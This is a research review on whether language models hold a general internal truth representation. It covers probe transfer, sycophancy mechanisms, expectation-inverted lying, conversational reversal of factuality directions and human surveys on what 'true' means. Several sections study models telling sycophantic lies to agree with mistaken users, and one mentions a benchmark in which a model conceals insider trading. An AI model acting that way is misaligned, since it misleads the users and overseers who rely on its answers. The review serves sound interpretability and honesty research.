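| Kind of truth | Counted as true | Counted as false | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. | The meaning of a word |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. | The world |
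| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. | Logic |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. | The story |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", said of breaking a promise to a sick friend | "This is not wrong", said of the same action | What people generally recognise as ethical |

The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four datasets, and the researchers filtered its statements by hand. Gemini first wrote true claims, then made them false by adding a word like "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The ethical cases come from an older dataset of short descriptions of actions. For the empirical claims, the researchers asked Gemini for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts, so this dataset cannot separate facts from accepted opinion.

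The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model. For the first four kinds, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact" and the statement followed as the model's reply. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over the reply.

Probes trained on one kind of truth generally worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. Wording could explain part of this, because words like "not" appear mainly in the false versions. But a score of 0.99 requires much more than detecting "not". If half of the false statements and none of the true ones contained it, a probe that detected only this word would have an AUROC of 0.75, because it would rank a true statement and a false one correctly whenever the false one contained "not" and half the time otherwise.

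The fictional statements show that the shared signal does not simply follow facts about the world. Captain America is not a real person, yet probes trained on ordinary facts classify the claim about his name as true. People would also accept it, because they understand it as a claim about the story. In all five datasets, the "true" reply is the one a well-informed person would be expected to give. Good transfer among the datasets is therefore as much evidence for a signal of accepted answers as for a signal of truth.

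### Agreeing with a mistaken expert

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. To study it, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question, adding a short biography of the user (a Stanford physics professor, for example) and the answer the user preferred. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie.

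Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred the model's original answer and the model gave it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot separate lies from honest answers by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's preferred answer on 8.5% of the questions, and did so less often when its original answer had been confident or correct.

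Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were only slightly better than chance at telling these lies from honest answers. Transfer in the other direction was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.60 from sycophancy to definitions. The results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

However, the label "lie" assumes that the model still holds its original view after hearing from the professor. An expert's opinion is evidence, and it might reasonably change a person's mind. If it changed the model's mind too, a good belief detector should rate both answers as believed, which would give an AUROC near 0.5. The weak transfer could therefore mean either that the probes missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect.

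*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models do register the user's error. In twelve models, many of the attention heads that responded most to a user's false claim also responded most to false statements presented on their own. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in a small model, its rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements presented on their own barely changed. This suggests that the heads help the model avoid agreeing with users' false claims.

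Probes trained on sycophancy prompts also transferred to plain true and false statements in Pandey's experiments, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth. The paper suggests that ordinary probes learn too many details of their own task, while a difference of averages captures what the tasks share. But it also describes the probe behind these scores as a logistic regression on whole activations, so that explanation may not account for why the scores are higher than Ying's.

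Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a different mechanism in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They selected questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt from about layer 12, before the model began to retrieve its answer at layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried this information. Replacing the output of four of them with their output from the same question without an opinion reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

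The heads that normally retrieve the correct answer instead retrieved the user's answer. This suggests that the user's opinion redirects the model's search, rather than making the model suppress a right answer it has already worked out. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. In Pandey's prompts, the user asks whether their own answer is correct, which invites the model to check it, while Chen and colleagues' prompts ask the original question and mention the user's opinion in passing.

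### When the user expects a falsehood

In ordinary conversation, a true reply is usually also the one the user expects. Ying and colleagues separated truth from expectation with a test they call expectation-inverted lying, in which the user expects a false statement, so a false reply is honest and a true one is deceptive. The table shows how two possible signals would respond to the claim about chromosomes.

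| The user expects | Reply | Label | Signal for literal truth | Signal for the expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Humans have 23 pairs. | Honest | High | High |
| A fact | Humans have 24 pairs. | Dishonest | Low | Low |
| A falsehood | Humans have 24 pairs. | Honest | Low | High |
| A falsehood | Humans have 23 pairs. | Dishonest | High | Low |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the signals, but training a probe on the last two rows and testing it on the first two can. If the model represents only whether a reply is expected, the probe should transfer perfectly. If the model represents only literal truth, the probe will learn to label falsehoods as honest and rank every ordinary pair in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.

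The actual score was about 0.28, so the probe ranked roughly 72% of pairs in the wrong order. It had apparently learned more about whether the replies were literally true than about whether they were expected. This is evidence against the idea that truth probes detect only the answer a user wants, though the score is far from the 0 that a pure truth signal would produce.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the opposite result with Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a "factuality" direction from yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The direction now ranked false answers above true ones, so it seemed to follow the reply appropriate under the new rule.

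Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a direction that ranked true answers higher with or without the rule. Even this direction could reverse over a longer conversation, such as one where the model discusses whether it is conscious, or one where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The reversal affected questions about the conversation's topic, while the direction still worked for general science questions.

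Replaying another model's script produced similar changes, while a text clearly presented as a science fiction story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adopting a role that the conversation calls for. Their probes read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", whereas Ying's average activations over a whole reply. A one-word answer may depend more on what the model is expected to say. The two teams also used different models, so the reason for their different results is unclear.

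### Measuring whether two directions agree

Earlier studies often compared truth directions by the angle between them. This can mislead, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The ordinary cosine leaves out Σ.

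Suppose an activation holds two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the directions look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give similar scores because both give the same weight to the number that varies most.

The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This result reveals less about truth than it may seem to, because if a probe sorts a dataset almost perfectly, a second probe whose scores correlate with it should do well too. Ying and colleagues also found R² values of at least 0.957 in simulations with artificial data unrelated to language.

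But the result affects how to read earlier work. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, found that truth directions with and without an instruction were almost at right angles. Such directions may still rank statements similarly, so transfer scores are better evidence than angles of whether they carry the same signal.

### Separating general and specific directions

To look for general directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all the domains together and removed the direction it found. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation h with

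h′ = h − (h · v)v

After this step, the activations no longer vary along v, so the next probe has to use another direction. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a benchmark in which a model conceals insider trading. Later directions also worked across domains.

The researchers then removed directions shared by only some domains and trained separate probes on what remained. Most of the resulting directions worked well in their own domain but performed near chance in the others. Some may reflect quirks of a dataset rather than a special kind of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the statements Gemini wrote may contain such quirks.

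Another test erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, but transferred well to some domains and failed on others. A mathematical model of the results relied mostly on directions shared by three to six domains. This fits a set of overlapping signals better than a single truth direction with a few exceptions.

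Steering gave a different picture of which directions matter. Ying and colleagues used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If a model initially gave the correct answer 4 times the probability of the wrong one, the specific directions would raise that ratio to 4.2 and the general direction would lower it to 3.7. The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

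These effects were small, and smallest on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The test also favoured the specific directions, because all the questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction mixes factual truth with information about sycophancy, and a direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. A test in which users push for wrong answers might rank the directions differently.

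### What assistant training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they came from. Probes transferred between sycophancy and the five kinds of truth with an AUROC of about 0.74 in the base model, but 0.62 and 0.59 after assistant training. The researchers suggest that this separation between sycophancy and truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, however, the corresponding drop in alignment appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

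Assistant training does not seem to greatly change how models represent plain facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained a probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the chat version. The probe classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the chat version itself. Steering with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering with the chat version's.

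The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction reduced them only to 95%. So Du and colleagues' methods can detect a change, which makes their finding that the truth direction is stable more convincing.

Chen and colleagues help explain how truth and sycophancy could diverge while the representation of plain facts stays the same. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with outputs from runs without the user's opinion and measured how far this restored the original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten heads that carried the opinion most strongly in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. A matching test of the heads that retrieve answers gave about 0.12 in both models. The opinion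 heads existed before assistant training, but the training seems to have made them more influential.

### One concept or several properties

A probe trained on all the domains together also worked on sycophancy and inverted expectations. This may be because the model has a single concept of truth with local variants, and varied training data help the probe find what the variants share. But a joint probe can also succeed by adding up unrelated signals.

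Suppose activations for factual statements have the form (t, 0), where t is 1 for true and −1 for false, and activations for answers to an expert have the form (0, s), where s is 1 for honest and −1 for sycophantic. A probe trained on facts learns the direction (1, 0). It gives every answer to an expert a score of 0, so it performs at chance on them. A joint probe can learn (1, 1) and classify both groups perfectly, although the two signals have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why general directions steer poorly.

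This explanation cannot account for the transfer from definitions to empirical claims, because that probe was not trained on any empirical claims. The evidence therefore favours a shared signal for plain statements. The evidence for sycophancy is more mixed, since Pandey found better transfer and the joint probe had been trained on labelled examples of the problem.

A harder test of a general signal is to leave whole types of task out of a probe's training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. The hyperplane is the boundary between activations that a probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new questions from that benchmark but 54% accurate on other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

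Training probes on 41 datasets raised their accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70%. Asking the model directly whether the answers were correct gave 65%. When the training data included the test datasets, the best probe reached 79%. Adding more tasks generally improved the results, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The accuracy on unseen tasks is evidence of a signal that extends beyond the training tasks, but 70% is well short of what a universal truth detector should achieve if the model knows most of the answers.

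The signal may also reflect more than truth. In one group of test tasks, the correct answer was the most plausible ending to a story or the most plausible description of what would happen next. For many datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising machine-written text. They did not test whether steering along the direction changed the model's answers.

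The inverted requests create a further problem for the idea of a single concept. To work on both these requests and ordinary facts, a joint probe must rate the false statement "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" as dishonest when the user wants a fact and honest when the user wants a falsehood. A direction that makes this distinction has to combine factual accuracy with answering in good faith, and English speakers call both "truthful".

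## What people mean by "true"

English speakers also disagree about whether a sincere mistake can be true. Suppose Maria and Peter are having dinner before a party. Peter asks whether Tom is at the party, and Maria says that he is, because Tom told her he would be there. When they arrive, they find that Tom has changed his plans and is not there. Was Maria's answer true or false?

Philosophers generally expect everyone to say "false", as Ricciardi and Reuter point out in *Truth and Perspective* (2025), but in surveys roughly half of the participants say "true". Language models learn the word "true" largely from human text, so a model's truth signal might mix fitting the facts with being sincere or having good reasons.

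### Surveys about Maria

A 2026 study in the journal *Cognition* compared people's answers to this question with their general ideas about truth. According to Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True*, the researchers first asked 200 participants how similar truth is to related concepts. These included "fact" and "reality" for correspondence, "justification" and "reason" for coherence, and "honesty" and "transparency" for authenticity. Many participants' answers partly fitted all three notions, but 55% were closest to correspondence. Three months later, 128 of them judged Maria's answer, and 68 called it false while 60 called it true. Their earlier answers modestly predicted their verdicts.

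The 60 people who said "true" may not all have meant the same thing by it. Maria was sincere and had a good reason for what she said, so we can't tell from her case whether they were judging authenticity or coherence.

*Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, by Huber, Künstle and Reuter, appears to report an earlier analysis of the same experiment, so it should not count as independent evidence. On each trial, participants saw one word above two others and chose which of the two was more similar to it. An algorithm then drew a map for each participant, placing words close together if that person had judged them similar. The researchers predicted that participants whose maps placed "truth" closer to the words for facts than to those for authenticity would call Maria's answer false.

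The predictions were right for 68% of the people who said "false" and 72% of those who said "true", where guessing would average 50%. But the researchers tested the predictions on only 58 of the 129 people who returned, choosing those whose maps most clearly grouped the words by theory, so the method may work less well for everyone else.

In a preliminary study, Huber and colleagues asked 149 people to list three features of "truth", "true" or "falsehood". For "truth" and "true", about 70% wrote "honest" or a similar word, while only about 40% mentioned facts or reality. For "falsehood", about 70% wrote "lie". These associations are weak evidence about what the words mean, since people asked to list features of teeth might well mention dentists. In the main experiment, participants compared the words directly, and correspondence fitted their comparisons best, followed by authenticity and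 then coherence.

### Sincere mistakes and lucky answers

*Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* (Reuter and Brun, 2021) used similar stories, as well as reversed versions in which the speaker was right by luck. About 45 people read each story.

| Story | Fits the facts | Fits what the speaker had learned | Sincere | Share who said "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert says Jill is at the party because she told him she would go. She has changed her plans and is not there. | No | Yes | Yes | 59.6% |
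| A collector says that a watch she bought is in her safe. A burglar has stolen it. | No | Yes | Yes | 56.8% |
| Robert says Jill is at the party, forgetting that she told him she would not go. She has changed her plans and is there. | Yes | No | Yes | 65.2% |
| A collector forgets that she bought a watch and says it is not in her safe. A burglar has stolen it. | Yes | No | Yes | 35.4% |

No single notion explains these results. Nearly everyone should have said "true" in all four cases if the word meant only "sincere", and only in the last two if it meant only "fits the facts". In the final story, 54.2% called the answer false although it was both sincere and accurate. This fits the coherence notion, but some participants may have judged whether the collector owned such a watch, and she still did.

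A simpler explanation for the first two stories is that people heard "true" as "truthful" and wanted to say that the speaker wasn't lying. Reuter and Brun tested this with the story of the stolen watch. When they asked only whether the collector's answer was true, 71.1% said it was. A second group could first say that she had answered to the best of her knowledge, and then only 51.1% called her answer true. In a third group, 44.7% called it "correct", a word people are less likely to confuse with "truthful".

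The drop from 71.1% to 51.1% was only marginally significant, but it suggests that some people confuse the two words. Of the 31 people in the first group who said "true" and explained why, six used words related to lying or truthfulness. Fourteen people in the group referred to the information the collector had. Reuter and Brun count this as evidence for coherence, but some of the explanations they quote are unclear. For example, "She told the truth based on what she knew at the time" could also mean that she was honest.

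### Changing the question

Ricciardi and Reuter asked about Maria in six ways. They also used a parallel story in which Sally says that Joe is in Boston, unaware that his job interview there has been cancelled. Each of the 435 participants in the analysis read one story and answered one version of the question. The table combines the results for both stories.

| Question, as worded for Maria | Share who said "yes" |
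|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

Almost everyone, then, agrees that it is not true that Tom is at the party. People disagree when the question mentions Maria or her statement. Since Ricciardi and Reuter assigned the questions at random, the gap between 41% and 3% suggests that almost four in ten people would call Maria's answer true while denying that what she claimed is true.

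The paper discusses several explanations. "True" might have two meanings, correspondence and coherence. It might have one meaning that always depends on someone's information, so that people can apply it from Maria's point of view or their own. Or it might mean only correspondence, with some people charitably adding "as far as she knew" when the question mentions her. Participants' reports fit all of these. Of those who said "yes", 76% reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who said "no".

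The final possibility is that people replace "true" with "truthful". Ricciardi and Reuter note that "honest" makes sense in place of "true" in the other questions, but not in "Is it true that Tom is at the party?", which almost everyone answered "no". People who said "yes" also rated Maria's or Sally's honesty as more important, at 3.65 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.81 among those who said "no".

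Mankowitz (2024), in *One “True” Meaning*, argues that there is no linguistic evidence that "true" has several meanings. Linguists can detect such words by checking whether someone can sensibly apply and deny the word in the same sentence. "Dog", for example, can mean any member of the species or only a male, so someone could say of a female, "That is a dog, but it isn't a dog." Mankowitz suggests testing "true" by having characters in stories use the word and asking people how natural the dialogue sounds. In Maria's case, a character might say, "Her answer was true, but it wasn't true." If people found this natural, it would be better evidence for two meanings than disagreement over whether her answer was true.

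Mankowitz also objects that Reuter and Brun's failure to find a significant majority for "true" or "false" in the stories about sincere mistakes is not evidence that the word is ambiguous. Participants might have been confused by the task. The six questions make general confusion less likely, because confused people should have split about evenly on all of them, but the percentages ranged from 90% to 3%. Still, the results do not show that "true" has several meanings, since most of Ricciardi and Reuter's explanations require only one.

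### When the speaker means to deceive

A source's bad intentions can make people less willing to call its statements true. In the first of two experiments in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023), 672 Americans read real scientific findings alongside invented news reports about them. The reports followed from the findings but had a political slant. One finding was that unsafe abortion causes between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths worldwide, and the report said that "up to 13.2%" of maternal deaths were due to abortion. The more participants thought an outlet meant to mislead, the less likely they were to call its report true (r = −0.56). This correlation could also arise because people who consider a report false infer that the outlet meant to mislead.

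The second experiment removed this ambiguity by stating the source's intention. In one of its 24 stories, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports either 499 or 500. Some of the 509 participants read that the journalist wanted to inform the public accurately, and others read that the journalist wanted to exaggerate the politician's popularity. Although all participants knew the real number, they called reports false more often when they judged that the source meant to deceive.

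They also called reports true more often when they judged that the source was approximating, even though 500 is further from 463 than 499 is. People often use "500" to mean "about 500", so this result does not require an unusual notion of truth. If people are less willing to allow a dishonest source this flexibility, that may also explain part of the effect of deception.

Oktar and colleagues suggest that people may also refuse to call a deceptive claim true because they do not want to mislead others or make its source seem more credible. In that case, their verdicts reflect what they are willing to endorse more than what they think truth is.

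### Intuitive theories of truth

Oktar and colleagues propose that people have intuitive theories of truth, like their intuitive theories of physics, which work well enough in daily life but don't match the actual laws. They suggest studying how people decide whether a statement can be true at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. Different considerations can matter in each decision. Someone who thinks questions about God have no discoverable answers may deny that claims about God can be true or false. People assert "birds lay eggs", although not every bird does, because it helps listeners generalise usefully. Someone might tell a tourist that "these mushrooms kill" when they are only mildly poisonous, to keep the tourist safe.

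Oktar and colleagues doubt that language models evaluate truth with the same mechanisms as people, partly because models cannot check statements against the world. But they consider it plausible that training could teach models to mimic people's intuitive theories, including social norms about how much evidence is enough. Training text probably contains many disputes in which people apply different standards. Reason describes an imagined argument about climate change in which one side posts data and the other replies by accusing it of bad faith.

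We have not found a study that tests language models on cases like Maria's, but we can use the surveys to estimate what to expect from a signal that reflects a mix of people's notions of truth. It should be about 0.03 for "It is true that Tom is at the party" and 0.41 for "Maria's answer is true".

Such a gap would still be hard to interpret, because a model with a single concept of truth could produce it by judging Maria's answer from her point of view, as some people may do. The size of the gap is also hard to predict, because people who answer "true" in a survey may rarely use the word that way in writing. Ricciardi and Reuter raise the possibility that the effect arises only in such experiments.

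Researchers could adapt the rally experiment into another test by giving a model the real attendance and the journalist's figure, and changing only the journalist's stated intention. A signal that tracks factual accuracy should stay the same, whereas one that tracks people's verdicts should fall when the journalist means to deceive.

### Why benchmarks would barely register the difference

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such habits. Suppose that 5% of the statements in a test set are sincere mistakes, and that 45% of people would call a sincere mistake true. If one randomly chosen person labels each statement, the expected share of labels that differ from the facts for this reason is

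0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225

This is about 2% of all labels (22 or 23 in a set of 1,000). If a large panel voted on each label, almost none would change, because 45% is a minority.

Even 2% is probably too high for most test sets, because their statements have no speakers. The closest survey questions are therefore the one about the statement in quotation marks, to which 17% said "yes", and the one about whether Tom is at the party, to which 3% did. Only 8 or 9 labels in 1,000 would change at the 17% rate, and 1 or 2 at the 3% rate. TruthfulQA contains many more sincere mistakes, but its written standard of literal truth is meant to keep them from counting as true.

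Other sources of error can easily hide an effect this small. For example, the outside researcher who checked TruthfulQA's answer key disagreed with it more often than this. Test sets are also often small. Poulis and colleagues used a held-out set of 478 city statements. If a probe is right 90% of the time, chance alone will often move its measured accuracy on a set that size by two percentage points. In training text, ordinary false beliefs probably add much more noise than disagreements about the word "true".

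A probe could even get a perfect score while tracking the blend. Suppose it gives true statements a score of 1, sincere mistakes 0.45 and other falsehoods 0. Every true statement then ranks above every false one, so the AUROC is 1. A signal that treats sincere mistakes as fully true would also do well. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 statements are true, 50 are sincere mistakes and 450 are other falsehoods. Each true statement ranks above 90% of the false ones and ties with the other 10%. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is

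0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Reuter and Brun's stories would separate the candidates much better. Suppose a test set contained equal numbers of sincere mistakes, labeled false, and lucky answers, like Robert's when he forgets what Jill told him, labeled true. A signal for the facts would have an AUROC of 1. A signal for coherence with the speaker's information would rank every pair in the wrong order and have an AUROC of 0. A signal for sincerity would have an AUROC of 0.5, because all the speakers mean what they say.

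## Why a predictor of text might track truth

Training rewards a base model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Some researchers conclude from this that a model can learn which statements fit together, or which ones people accept, but not which ones are true. Others reply that a model has to keep track of the facts that text describes in order to predict it well.

### Coherence or consensus

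Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, call language models coherence engines. On their account, a model links "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" because these words often appear together, and it continues a prompt in whatever way best fits such patterns. When the training text contains little about a subject, such as an obscure scholar, the model makes up plausible details. They argue that the model cannot detect this, because a rarely mentioned fact and a nonexistent one both produce only a weak pattern.

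They support this with experiments in which a separate program checked each answer against a database and blocked any it could not confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answers got through. But such a filter would block false answers from any source, even a random one, so the result is weak evidence about what the model represents. Orgad and colleagues' probes could often identify questions on which a model's answers varied, which also counts against the claim that models cannot detect gaps in their knowledge.

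Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue instead that a consensus theory of truth suits chat models best. On this theory, a model's sentence is correct if it meets the norms that people enforce, for example through their ratings. Arai and Tsugawa draw on inferentialism, which the philosopher Robert Brandom developed. It explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inferences and by the norms of a community, not by a link between words and things. They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". They argue that a model would probably come to believe this, because its only contact with the world is through the people who write its training text, rate its answers and talk to it.

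As the apple example shows, false evidence can mislead a model, but it can mislead people too. Someone who had never seen an apple and read the same sentence in every book would believe it. Changing that one sentence would also leave many others that conflict with it, such as recipes and explanations of the red pigment in apple skin. Ratings are a doubtful standard of truth as well, because raters may reward a model for agreeing with their mistakes. Under a consensus theory, such an answer is wrong only if some wider community overrules the raters.

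### When events prove people wrong

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the goal of training does not settle what a model represents. An investor may care only about profit, but true beliefs about companies help her earn it. In the same way, tracking truth could help a model predict the next token. But accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some situations, so Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether models track truth a largely empirical question.

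Tracking truth could help a model predict a story in which a whole group is mistaken. For example, a mother bakes cookies and her children all want some, but they do not know that their father has already eaten them. When the children run into the kitchen, the text will probably describe an empty plate, although every child believed the cookies were there. A model that relied on the children's average opinion would predict the wrong words.

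*The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a psychological test of the same ability in children. Children over about four say that Sally will look for her marble in the basket, where she believes it is, even if it is somewhere else. To predict the whole story, a model needs to track both Sally's belief, which determines where she looks, and the marble's location, which determines what she finds.

A general model of the world may also be easier to learn than a separate one for each text. Water is wet and fire burns in most fantasy novels too, so a language model could store these facts once and treat magic as an exception.

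In fiction, the author decides what happens, so a model might learn only what narrators present as fact. Tracking the real world is more useful for predicting factual writing, because people often write after events have proved someone wrong. If every engineer considers a bridge safe and it collapses, later reports will describe the collapse. A model that represented how steel bears loads might predict those reports better than one that represented only the engineers' opinions. But this advantage exists only if somebody discovers the mistake and writes about it. Otherwise, a model that represents the mistaken belief as true will predict the text at least as well as one that represents the facts correctly.

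A model trained on sequences can learn about something the sequences never state. Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board, and changing this representation changed its predictions. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers this the strongest case for what a model can learn from a record alone. But Othello moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out much of the world.

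### Inferring the kind of author

Even if truth helps prediction, a model has to learn it from text that mixes truths and falsehoods without labelling them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this by recognising kinds of authors. No author is right about everything, but authors who are reliable on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call a cluster of similar authors a persona. In their account, a model infers from the start of a text which persona its author probably belongs to, and continues in the same way. For example, the question "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" suggests an author who would give a false answer.

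The first search for personas used TruthfulQA to test Alpaca, an early chat model. A probe that received only the question could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. Alpaca had not yet written an answer, so the probe must have relied on something else, perhaps misleading wording or the difficulty of the question.

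They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. The questions had little factual content in common, so Alpaca must have learned something more general than a set of new facts. It might have learned a simple habit of answering "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

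To control what a model learns from, Joshi and colleagues also invented arithmetic operators with two meanings each. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 under one meaning (addition) and 1 under the other (subtraction). They picked one meaning at random and called it true. Each line of training text named an author and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". They trained small models on two kinds of data, each with four authors:

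- With a truthful group, authors A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time.
- Without a truthful group, each author was truthful about a different set of operators.

The researchers then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe scored higher when the data contained a truthful group, at 8, 12, 16 and 20 operators. Its scores also varied more without one. This supports the idea that a general signal develops more readily when reliable authors have something in common.

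It is less clear that the signal indicates truth. If the researchers had swapped the labels "true" and "false" in the data that included a truthful group, C and D would have become the truthful authors without any change to the equations. A model can learn from such data that two groups disagree, but not which group is right. For that, it would need further evidence, such as events that prove one group wrong more often than the other.

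In a related experiment, the models seemed to compute both answers. Before the models wrote their answers, one probe could read the true answer from their activations with 92% to 100% accuracy, and another could read the false answer with 79% to 96%. Accuracy was below 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The probes could read both answers whether the equation came from a truthful author or an untruthful one, so the models apparently selected the answer that suited the author. If larger models work the same way, further training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts.

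### True statements near other true statements

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that does not depend on an author's style. It starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so recognising the first falsehood helps a model predict the second.

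They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Among the events with definite labels, 2.1% had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would consist of two events that had not happened. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. But the labels apply to events rather than statements. "The minister did not resign" is a true sentence about an event that did not happen, so the clustering is only weak evidence that false statements occur together.

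For their main experiments, they created training examples with four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are the answers that follow them. If the answers are capital cities, an example might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With g(x) as the correct answer for x, the rule is

with probability ρ: y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′)

with probability 1 − ρ: y and y′ are both random answers

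Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and there are 20 possible answers. A model that ignores the first pair should give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. A model that knows whether the first pair follows the true or the random rule can give "Tokyo" a probability of 1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. With a very large number of possible answers, knowing this reduces the average prediction error by

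H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. It is largest, at 1 bit, when ρ is 0.5, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% of the examples are true.

A one-layer model can detect a false pair by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. When it reaches "Japan" in "France Paris Japan", attention combines information from "France" and "Paris". "France" contributes positive values for "Paris", the memorised answer, and negative values for "France". "Paris" contributes the opposite, so the two contributions cancel out. In "France Lima Japan", they do not cancel, because "Lima" belongs with Peru, and extra values remain in the activation.

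The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length. As a toy example, suppose the activation is (3, 0) after a true pair and (3, 4) after a false one, where the second number is what remains of the comparison. The lengths are 3 and 5, so rescaling both to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first number was the same in both cases, but now it differs, so a linear probe can use it to distinguish true pairs from false ones. This helps because, in the real model, what remains of the comparison appears in different places for different false pairs, and a linear probe can't detect it directly. Rescaling also weakens the signal for "Tokyo" after a false pair, so the model predicts "Tokyo" less confidently.

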